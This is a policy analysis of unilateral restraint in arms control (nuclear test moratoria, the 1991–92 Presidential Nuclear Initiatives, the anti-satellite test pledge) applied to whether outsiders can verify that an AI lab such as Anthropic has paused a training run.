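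Gorbachev's testing moratorium was a much larger sacrifice than Kennedy's 1963 pledge, which still allowed underground tests. It followed several of Osgood's rules, but Gorbachev kept repeating one large concession instead of making a variety of smaller ones, so the extensions gave Washington little new information about whether he could be trusted.

President Ronald Reagan's officials refused to join the moratorium, which they called propaganda. They said the Soviet Union had sped up its testing beforehand, so it could pause without much loss. They recalled that it had ended the informal halt of 1958–61 with a large series of tests it had clearly prepared in advance, and they argued that nobody could adequately verify a ban. Above all, they said the United States needed to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, both to develop new warheads and to make sure existing ones worked.

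The suspicion of propaganda was reasonable at first, because Gorbachev had chosen a symbolic date and stood to gain in Western public opinion whether Reagan accepted or refused. But he kept the halt in place through 1986, although this put the Soviet military at some disadvantage. In July of that year, American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, installed seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. A government interested only in publicity would have had less reason to allow this.

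The seismometers also made the halt easier to observe, though they were not a full verification system, because the agreement was private and they could have missed some very small tests. The Reagan administration still moved no closer to joining the moratorium. If doubts about verification had been its main objection, it could have proposed better monitoring as a condition for stopping. Instead, it asked for better ways to measure the size of explosions, which would help enforce a limit on tests but would be unnecessary under a complete ban. The administration wanted to keep testing even if the Soviet Union really had stopped, so this was another case of Deadlock.

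### Restraint that paid off at home, or years later

A state can benefit from its own restraint even if its rival ignores it. The British cuts of 1906 were due to save about £1.5 million in the following year's budget. President Carter's ban on commercial reprocessing helped the United States avoid an expensive commitment. After President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, no company came forward to run the Barnwell plant, partly because uranium had become cheap. Britain opened its new plant at Windscale in 1994 and closed it in 2018, after most of its customers had lost interest.

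Nixon's decision also did less harm to American security than the size of the Soviet programme might suggest. According to Leitenberg, the delivery systems the Soviet military produced could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. The danger was mainly to Europe and China. These are good reasons for a state to hold back without waiting for its rival, but they do not show that the rival's behaviour changed.

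The best argument that these cases ended too soon to judge is that Gorbachev's moratorium changed American politics before it changed American policy. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted by 234 to 155 to withhold money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, provided the Soviet Union observed the same limit. House leaders dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik, but supporters of a test ban kept returning to the idea. In September 1992 Congress passed a law that halted American tests for nine months, restricted them after that and set a 1996 deadline for ending them.

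Gorbachev may have influenced Congress without winning over the president. While the Soviet Union was not testing, members who wanted to stop American testing could argue that the United States did not need to test to keep up. The seismometers in Kazakhstan helped them answer the objection that nobody could detect cheating. The 1986 vote is good evidence of this influence because its terms explicitly depended on Soviet restraint.

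The connection with 1992 is much weaker. The United States had carried out dozens more tests in the meantime, and the Soviet Union had dissolved. Gorbachev had announced a second moratorium in October 1991, which Russia continued, and France had suspended its own tests in April 1992. President George H. W. Bush opposed the 1992 testing restrictions, but a month before an election he signed them into law in a spending bill that also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state.

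Any of these events could explain the vote better than a moratorium that had ended more than five years earlier. The first halt probably helped build the coalition in Congress that was ready to act when the Cold War ended. A historian would need evidence to give it more credit than that, such as evidence that members who voted for the law in 1992 had changed their minds because of the Soviet halt in 1985 and 1986.

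## When has unverified restraint been matched, and how long did it last?

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all refrained from nuclear testing for almost three years between 1958 and 1961, nearly twice as long as Gorbachev later did alone. The Soviet Union then exploded more than 50 bombs in about two months, and Reagan's officials cited this when arguing against Gorbachev's halt.

### The test moratorium of 1958–1961

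On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA. The Soviet Union was giving up little, because it had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to start one. The United States went ahead with more than 70 tests between April and October. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty would open in Geneva. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September, and both sides hurried to finish their tests before the talks.

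The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November, after the American halt had begun. Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its offer, but he kept to it anyway. If he had resumed testing in response, as tit-for-tat requires, the halt might have ended in its first week.

The American promise expired at the end of 1959. Eisenhower said the United States was free to test again but would give notice first, and Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. This left little to sustain the halt for its last twenty months, though it survived France's first nuclear test in February 1960. CNA describes domestic pressure to resume testing, technical doubts about checking compliance with a treaty, and each side's wish to outdo the other in public opinion. The Japan Times (2011) also emphasises that the weapons establishments had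 pushed for more tests from the beginning.

In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would resume nuclear testing in the autumn. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later recalled objecting that new tests would mostly help the Americans. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August, and on 30 August the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. The first explosion followed two days later. On 30 October the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb in history, with a yield of about 50 megatons.

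The United States answered with a small underground test on 15 September. Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", quoted in Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. American atmospheric tests did not resume until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet ones did.

Herbert Scoville of the CIA thought the Soviet Union had probably been arranging the logistics for nuclear tests since the spring of 1961 and building up its northern test site since July, according to minutes in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a collection of American diplomatic records. He said Soviet design work had continued vigorously since 1958. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told the same meeting that the United States would find it hard to test quickly and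 effectively underground, and would not be ready to test in outer space for another two years.

In a speech in March 1962, Kennedy said the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also argued that an open society could not keep its best scientists preparing for tests that might never happen, so a long halt would damage American laboratories more than Soviet ones. Fifteen months later he nevertheless pledged not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests, without asking for inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the 1963 test ban treaty on condition that the United States stayed ready to resume atmospheric testing. Such readiness reduces the danger of being the only side to hold back.

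There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union secretly exploded large bombs during the halt. The Americans could detect Soviet tests above a certain size, but they could not reliably tell whether the Soviet Union was preparing to test. From January 1960, American scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 experiments in which a little plutonium or uranium underwent fission, releasing less energy than a pound of TNT. They were checking that warheads would not go off by accident, and American officials decided that such small releases did not count as tests.

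The moratorium does fairly well on the four tests. Both sides stopped nuclear testing that they badly wanted to continue, and each made its halt depend on the other's, without a treaty or inspectors. But public alarm about fallout pushed all three governments in the same direction, so the Soviet offer was not the only cause of the American halt. The moratorium also failed when restraint became harder to sustain. Once Soviet scientists had new designs to try and Khrushchev wanted to look strong over Berlin, neither American restraint nor the likelihood of an American response was enough to stop him from resuming tests.

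### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The largest matched reduction without verification came thirty years later. In a televised speech on 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap or withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with a similar list. After the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed Gorbachev's pledges on 29 January 1992 and added to them. These statements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

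| Tactical weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles | Destroy all, about 2,150 | Destroy all | Stop production too |
| Weapons on ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Remove all, destroy many, store the rest | Remove all, destroy some, store the rest | Destroy a third |
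| Warheads for air-defence missiles | None in service | Move to central bases, destroy some | Destroy half |
| Bombs and missiles for other aircraft | No cut in the speech | Store them if the United States did too | Destroy half |

Both presidents also took long-range weapons off alert: Bush took off bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles, and Gorbachev took off bombers and 503 missiles. Gorbachev also promised to cut his long-range warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 that the new START treaty allowed. According to a CIA paper of October 1991, republished by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, some of the 503 missiles were already out of service. Taking those missiles off alert was therefore not a new concession.

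*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, by the former American defence official Susan Koch, is the standard case study of the American decision. Bush's advisers prepared the package in about three weeks, and very few people knew of it. Koch explains that only two parts required anything from Moscow: proposals for talks and for a formal agreement, which became the START II treaty. The United States would carry out the rest whatever the Soviet Union did. Gorbachev learned of the plan from a letter and a telephone call only hours before the speech. Bush asked him and several allied leaders for their reactions, but there was no time to negotiate, and the two presidents exchanged no promises.

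Gorbachev answered Bush's cuts with his own in only eight days, but he did not need much persuading. The National Security Archive (2016), which publishes declassified documents, points out that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years before. So the influence ran in both directions, since Bush was partly responding to Soviet initiatives that the United States had earlier refused.

### Why neither side insisted on inspections

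START, which Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, had taken about nine years to negotiate. In August, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and the Soviet republics began to break away. Bush's advisers did not think they had time for another negotiation that long. The figure in the title of the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) covers only long-range warheads, and tactical ones were easier to steal or move. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, write that members of the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition movement, had already tried and failed to seize nuclear weapons.

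Inspection would also have been very difficult. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but a nuclear artillery shell fits in a van, and the gun that fires it also fires ordinary shells. Inspectors would have had to enter storage sites and examine warheads whose designs both governments kept secret.

More importantly, the United States no longer wanted many of these weapons. Its short-range missiles in West Germany had targets in Poland and Czechoslovakia, which were now friendly, and in East Germany, which was now part of the same country. According to Sokov and Potter, Washington also hoped to save money, and it faced growing opposition to nuclear weapons in Germany and South Korea. The Joint Chiefs even proposed eliminating all tactical weapons at sea, but civilians in the Pentagon insisted on keeping a large share of the cruise missile warheads in storage. They stayed there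 until the government decided in 2010 that they were redundant.

To include this preference in the stag hunt, suppose a state that holds back alone gets 3 instead of 0 because it is glad to be rid of the weapons. If its rival also holds back, the state gets 4 by holding back and 3 by not doing so. If its rival does not hold back, the state gets 3 by holding back and 2 by not doing so. It does better by holding back in both cases, so it has no reason to pay for inspections. Game theorists call this game Harmony, the opposite of Deadlock, the game in which Gorbachev's test moratorium failed. Bush seems to have been in this position for most of the weapons on his list.

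If Gorbachev already feared that separatists could seize Soviet nuclear weapons, he would have made his cuts anyway, and Bush's speech deserves little credit. This is quite likely for the weapons in the republics, which the Soviet army had begun to bring back to Russia before Bush spoke. The naval weapons are better evidence of reciprocation. They were less exposed to separatists, and the Soviet Union had kept them at sea while complaining for years about American nuclear weapons there. Within days of the American decision to withdraw those weapons, it promised to do the same. Sokov and Potter add that Gorbachev, who was losing power at home, wanted to improve his standing with Bush. Without the speech, he would probably have made some of the cuts, but more slowly and with fewer at sea.

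Along with his cuts, Gorbachev proposed negotiating a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons. The United States was not ready for such talks, and the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after his proposal.

### What became of the Russian promises

The CIA doubted at first that Moscow could do what it had promised. In a November 1991 assessment, excerpted by the Center for History and New Media, the agency calculated that fulfilling the pledges would mean destroying almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads, and predicted that the Soviet government would ask for American help. The United States later paid for much of the transport and storage of Russian warheads.

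The United States finished its cuts in 2003, five years late. Russia missed its deadline of 2000, and in 2004 told other governments that it had cut its tactical arsenal by 75 per cent and was almost done. Six months later its foreign ministry called the initiatives a gesture of goodwill that did not bind Russia, but the cuts continued. In 2007 General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, the head of Russia's warhead storage, said that Russia had destroyed all the warheads for its ground-launched weapons. He put the total cut at 75 per cent, more than the 64 per cent Russia had promised.

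Russia has never published the starting figure needed to interpret the percentage cut. Sokov and Potter cite an unofficial estimate of almost 22,000 Soviet tactical weapons in 1991. A cut of three-quarters would have left about 5,500, many of them due to be dismantled.

The lack of agreed definitions also caused trouble. When Bush and Gorbachev spoke of "central storage", the Americans meant sites far from the ships and missiles that could use the warheads, while the Russians meant any site that belonged to Verkhovtsev's department, including some on naval bases. Russia could therefore have kept warheads a short drive from its ships without breaking the pledge as Moscow understood it. From 1997 the two sides exchanged some figures through a NATO–Russia forum, but this stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999.

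American complaints grew from 2004 onwards. In 2020 the United States formally concluded that Russia was not keeping all of its promises, mainly because it still had nuclear warheads for its army's short-range missiles. The evidence was largely remarks by Russian officers and the deployment of the Iskander, a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Russia, which had said in 2018 that the initiatives remained relevant, denied the charge. The Federation of American Scientists criticised the 2020 compliance report more generally for making some claims without real evidence. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* says that a later American report found Russia in compliance with the initiatives. It is hard to see how both findings can be right, but when promises are this loose and there are no inspectors, an assessment depends heavily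 on who interprets the intelligence.

The initiatives have still outlasted most of the related arms treaties. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, and New START, the last limit on long-range warheads, expired in February 2026. Neither country has rebuilt anything like its tactical arsenal of 1991, but each kept its promises most reliably for the weapons it had least use for. Both have also moved away from parts of the initiatives. In 2023 Russia said that it had stationed tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and the US Congress has ordered the navy to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, due in the 2030s.

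Later presidents tried to repeat the method. In 2001 George W. Bush offered to cut the American long-range arsenal by two-thirds and suggested that Russia do the same without a formal agreement. Vladimir Putin was willing to match the cut but wanted a treaty, and he got a very short one. In 2013 Barack Obama proposed that both sides go a third below the New START limit by joint declaration. Russia refused unless the United States would also discuss missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Sokov and Potter conclude that Russia distrusts informal arrangements more than the United States does. Russia may also have had less to gain, since by then Moscow no longer feared losing control of its warheads.

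### The halt in nuclear explosions since the 1990s

The five oldest nuclear powers stopped testing one by one. Moscow carried out its last test in 1990 and declared a moratorium in 1991, Britain last tested in 1991, the United States stopped in 1992, and France and China stopped in 1996 (Bugos and Masterson, *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, 2021). No other case of restraint in this report has lasted longer, but it is hard to say how much of this restraint is unilateral.

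Britain stopped testing mainly because it had nowhere to test, rather than to match the American halt. It had tested its bombs in Nevada for thirty years, and Congress had closed the site to explosions. China had its own site at Lop Nur and kept testing. In July 1993 President Bill Clinton extended the American halt on condition that nobody else tested. China tested in October. Clinton ordered preparations for a possible American test but did not go through with one, and China carried out six more tests by July 1996. It then declared a moratorium as negotiators were finishing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. Almost four years of American restraint had not stopped Chinese testing. China probably stopped because the treaty was close and it had completed the warheads it wanted to test first.

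All five powers signed the treaty, but it is not in force because it must be ratified by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position and would not test unless the United States did. States that have signed are still supposed to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, so the halt in testing is not purely voluntary.

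The halt can be only partly verified. The treaty's organisation in Vienna runs a network of about 300 stations that monitors vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, and it makes the halt far easier to observe than the one of 1958. The treaty also provides for inspections of suspicious sites, but these cannot take place until the treaty enters into force.

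The halt in large nuclear tests has been almost perfect outside India, Pakistan and North Korea. Each of the five original nuclear powers can be confident that the others have not tested a bomb of the size that destroyed Hiroshima. Each also expects the others to resume testing if it does. That prospect is especially serious for the United States, which can use data from more than 1,000 past tests in computer simulations, while China has carried out only 45 tests. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and use them to catch up. The United States therefore has a good reason not to test, even if it does not trust its rivals.

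Governments cannot reliably detect small nuclear explosions, and they disagree about whether testing moratoria forbid them. The United States holds that any test that sets off a self-sustaining chain reaction is forbidden. Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* notes that one US compliance report described other countries' definitions of their moratoria as unclear. The United States accused Russia of forbidden experiments in 2019. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, denied this and alleged that the Americans might be putting their Nevada site on high alert. The readiness to test that Kennedy's generals wanted as insurance can look to a rival like preparation to break the moratorium.

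### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

At the end of October 2025, President Donald Trump directed the "Department of War", his name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) noted that warheads belong to the Energy Department, which already tests them in many ways without a nuclear explosion, and that some listeners thought he meant missiles. Within a week, Putin told officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests. His response shows that states can react very quickly to a threat to end restraint, even if they are slow to respond to restraint itself.

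In February 2026 a senior American official accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, later gave details, reported in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026). He said that instruments in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT on 22 June 2020, and that it was almost certainly an explosion, muffled by a large underground cavity. China called the allegations "outright lies" meant to excuse American tests. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no unusual activity in satellite images of Lop Nur and no conclusive evidence of an explosion. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, said that his network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but that it could detect only explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

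For explosions in hard rock, seismologists have used the formula *magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)*, with the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT, not much more than a large quarry blast. But if the bomb is suspended in a big enough cavity, the surrounding rock barely cracks, and the signal can be as weak as if the yield were about 70 times smaller. The same reading could therefore come from an explosion of nearly 400 tonnes. The formula is less reliable for such small events, but both figures fall below Floyd's threshold, so the fact that his network detected nothing neither confirms nor refutes Yeaw's claim.

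Yeaw said the United States would not remain at an "intolerable disadvantage" and was ready to match the alleged tests, though not with huge atmospheric ones. In March the under-secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, repeated the charge against Russia and China to a Senate committee. He said the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out underground explosions, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). By the autumn the Americans were also trying to get better at detecting muffled tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment that imitated one with ordinary explosives.

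If the accusations are true, Russia and China kept only the part of the moratorium that others could see. Even if they are false, a suspicion that nobody can check may end the moratorium. Inspectors at Lop Nur might have settled the question in 2020, when any evidence in the ground would have been fresh. In either case, thirty years without a large explosion is good evidence that observation and mutual deterrence restrain states, but much weaker evidence that one state's example restrained another.

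### The anti-satellite pledge

On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own old satellites with such a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their spacecraft.

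The pledge was narrow, since it left the United States free to build such missiles, to test them without hitting anything, and to develop lasers, jammers and satellites that attack other satellites. The United States had also shot down one of its own satellites in 2008, so it already knew it could do so. But inspectors were not needed to check compliance, because many countries and companies track objects in orbit and would notice the debris.

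Canada made the same promise in May 2022. New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France followed later that year, and by the end of 2023 the total had reached 37, including every member of the European Union. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the promise.

These numbers are little evidence of how rivals respond. Of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile (the United States, Russia, China and India), only the United States has made the pledge. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Russia objected that the pledge did nothing about weapons already built, and it and China prefer their own proposed treaty against weapons in space. Most of the 36 countries that joined the United States are its allies and had no anti-satellite missile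 tests planned, so they gave up as little as New Zealand did when it called on France to stop nuclear testing.

There were no public reports of a destructive test by Russia, China or India between the pledge and the middle of 2025. This is weak evidence that the pledge changed their behaviour. China had destroyed only one satellite, in 2007, and spent the fifteen years before Harris's speech testing similar missiles without creating lasting debris. India said after its 2019 test that it had shown what it needed to show. Russia seems to have shifted its effort to a different weapon. In 2024 American officials said that it was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on states not to put such weapons in orbit.

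Destructive anti-satellite tests are also so rare that a few years without one are normal. Russia, China and India carried out three between 2007 and 2021, or about one every five years. If such tests came at random at that rate and the American pledge had no effect, there would be a 55 per cent chance of seeing none in three years and a 37 per cent chance in five. The chance would not fall to 5 per cent until 2037, fifteen years after the pledge.

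## Can a rival tell whether an AI training run has been stopped?

A company that postpones a training run may keep its data centres as busy as before, and the delay leaves no trace like the debris from a missile strike on a satellite, which many countries can track. The company can let outsiders in to confirm the delay, but they may also learn how it builds its models.

### Why being checked can cost too much

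*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a similar trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. Each side needs enough information to know that the other is complying, but providing it may make a state easier to attack. For example, inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons also learn things that would help their country bomb it.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and another watches it. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, the first state will keep a promise not to arm when:

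*[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k*

Here *k* is the cost of a secret attempt to arm, *λ* is the chance that it succeeds before the other side can react, and *G* is how much better success is for the cheat than being caught and punished. *S* is the value of the deal, which the cheat risks losing, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

Suppose an attempt costs 1 and has a 0.1 chance of success, the deal is worth 10, and success is worth 50. The promise holds if the chance of detection is at least 1/3. If success is worth 80, the chance of detection must be at least 2/3. So a company that expects its next model to decide the contest needs much closer monitoring than one that expects a few months' lead.

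A state may refuse to be monitored more closely. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful arms limits of that period covered large warships, which governments could monitor by spying. Most Cold War arms agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

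When a state or lab restrains itself unilaterally, its rival gets no right to inspect anything. The rival has to rely on spies, intercepted messages, satellite images and whatever the other side chooses to disclose to detect a false claim. But Vaynman argues in a later book that states which had relied on informal understandings may turn to lightly monitored agreements when a change of leader or social unrest makes the future uncertain.

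*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies are harder to limit than others. It compares 24 technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. A reactor that makes fuel for bombs can look like one that generates electricity, but inspecting it reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces, so many states have accepted inspections. Shipyards contain many unrelated secrets, but observers can easily recognise a battleship's guns and armour without entering the shipyard.

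Countries have agreed on almost no arms control for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". In 1984, for example, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because other spacecraft could also attack satellites, and that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

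Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. They mainly considered whether inspectors could distinguish military AI systems from civilian ones, which might require access to the software. It is easier to tell whether a company is carrying out an enormous training run, because the run needs a great deal of equipment. But the company can use most of the same equipment to serve its customers, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell which it was doing might learn its training methods.

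They suggest managing what states do with AI instead of what states possess. This requires less intrusive checks, but other states can respond only after a violation has done its damage. A competitor that waits to see what a company releases has the same problem, because the training is over by then.

### What outsiders can observe

Data centres are hard to hide. Analysts can measure the buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations in satellite images, and permits and power contracts often show how much electricity a site will use. Chip makers' accounts and customs records give a rough idea of who is buying the hardware. Analysts can use this information to estimate the most training a company could be doing. For example, if each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site with 300 megawatts can run about 200,000 chips.

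In October 2026, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, roughly estimated in Mint that training a model significantly beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A small model trained on a single computer might be impossible to detect. But 200,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each use about as much electricity as 250,000 American homes, so a company would struggle to conceal a large run even if it hid the building.

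An evader could more easily conceal what its chips were doing. The professors point out that it would have to persuade the world for a long time that the chips were busy with something else, such as inference. A company with millions of customers could believably claim this, because many of its chips really are doing inference. The estimate will also go out of date, since better training methods reduce the number of chips a given model needs.

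A rival can learn little from electricity use when a company has plenty of other work for its chips. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that pretraining has begun. The data centre is certain to be running at full power if pretraining has begun, and 95 per cent likely to be if it hasn't. Seeing the data centre at full power should then raise the rival's estimate only to about 51 per cent.

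More detailed readings of electricity use might help, because in pretraining thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, which can make power use rise and fall sharply. A power company with second-by-second readings might notice this pattern, but a foreign analyst with a few satellite images would not, and data-centre operators already smooth out the swings to protect the grid. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of it consists of generating attempts at tasks, which is the same operation as answering customers.

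Product releases are easy to see but can be misleading. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and found three unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* TheZvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. When METR included the unreleased models, it estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

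A rival could also wrongly conclude that a lab has not paused. According to the technology newsletter Tech Trenches, Anthropic released two models on 9 November, after it had decided to postpone its next pretraining run. A competitor might have taken the release of these already trained models as evidence that Anthropic had not slowed down.

Rivals also learn from employees who change jobs or talk to journalists. These employees may be their best source on a run's purpose, since many people have to work on each run. But leaks are irregular, and confidentiality agreements and loyalty discourage them. A reliable leak can show that a company has started a run, but the absence of leaks is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

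A large nuclear explosion is much easier to identify than a training run. Foreign instruments can detect the ground shaking, and a government cannot pass off a blast the size of Hiroshima as routine industrial work. A training run uses electricity and produces heat, but so does other computing work in a data centre. Pretraining can last for months, though, which gives people more time to disclose it. A company could still use a pause to prepare its next run, as Soviet scientists prepared new bomb designs during the test moratorium of 1958–61.

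Inspectors with access to the chips could do far better. Suppose a company has 500,000 chips and is secretly using a tenth of them for pretraining. If inspectors choose 30 at random and can tell what each is doing, their chance of missing the run is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. The hard part is identifying what the chips are doing without copying the company's secrets.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, argues that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to check whether a rival has stopped a training run. These include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies. These methods would also be part of an agreement, so they would not help a competitor that had only another company's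 word that it had stopped.

### Whether evaluators could confirm Anthropic's delay

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's postponement of pretraining from November to January. Anthropic is the only source for both the original plan and the delay, and nobody outside the company will see when pretraining starts.

Embedded evaluators could help confirm when a training run began. Six METR employees at Anthropic now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should check whether companies keep their commitments and examine how they train models, and confirming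 a run's start date would fit that role.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot make all its safety information public, because some could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to study this information privately and publish their conclusions with supporting evidence. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

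In an earlier investigation, reported on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

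Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said a full explanation of the speed-up could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off in a commercial setting. His argument also concerns safety, because evidence that reassured competitors about one company's restraint could help them accelerate.

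A date reveals much less than a training method. Despite heavy redactions, the published report still included the months in which Anthropic finished training its unreleased models. Anthropic should therefore be able to let METR announce when the postponed run begins without giving away much of value. McCandlish said the investigation was separate from the embedded evaluators, but the evaluators could report a date in the same way.

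The original plan is harder to confirm. Evaluators could look for dated schedules, chip reservations and messages between engineers. They would also need to know whether Anthropic had the chips, data and code ready to start in November. If it didn't, it may have announced as restraint a delay that would have happened anyway. In future, a company could give evaluators its schedule before deciding whether to postpone a run, though it would then have a reason to write an optimistic one.

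A competitor must also trust the evaluator. Companies choose who reviews them, and before the arrangement with METR began, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR has evaluated models for OpenAI and other companies as well as Anthropic, so American competitors at least know its work.

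Evaluators with Anthropic's lowest level of access have less freedom. They investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Even an accurate report from one of them would reassure a competitor less, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

Anthropic also says that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable, although it may use the model for safety work immediately. This promise is harder to check than a start date because an evaluator would have to separate safety work from capability work, and the same experiment can serve both purposes. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay does not say that anyone checks the 14-day wait or publishes a record of how Anthropic used the model.

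### What a share prospectus can establish

Anthropic disclosed the delay before Amodei announced it. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, ahead of selling shares to the public, the company said it had recently decided to put off its next pretraining run by over a month to better protect the model's weights against theft, Tech Trenches reports. It also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

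A false statement in a prospectus is riskier than one in an essay. Under American law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration documents contain a materially false statement, generally without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. Saying that a run has been delayed therefore carries little risk if it is true but may lead to expensive lawsuits if it is false, which gives the statement some of the properties of a costly signal. Even Tech Trenches, otherwise scathing about the delay, accepts for this reason that Anthropic probably moved something.

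Anthropic told investors about the delay in a filing made before November began, so it is unlikely to have invented the story at the end of the month to explain a run that had failed to start on time. It might still have foreseen technical trouble in October. The passages that Tech Trenches quotes do not give the original start date, so they support the claim that Anthropic postponed the run but not that it was due to start in November.

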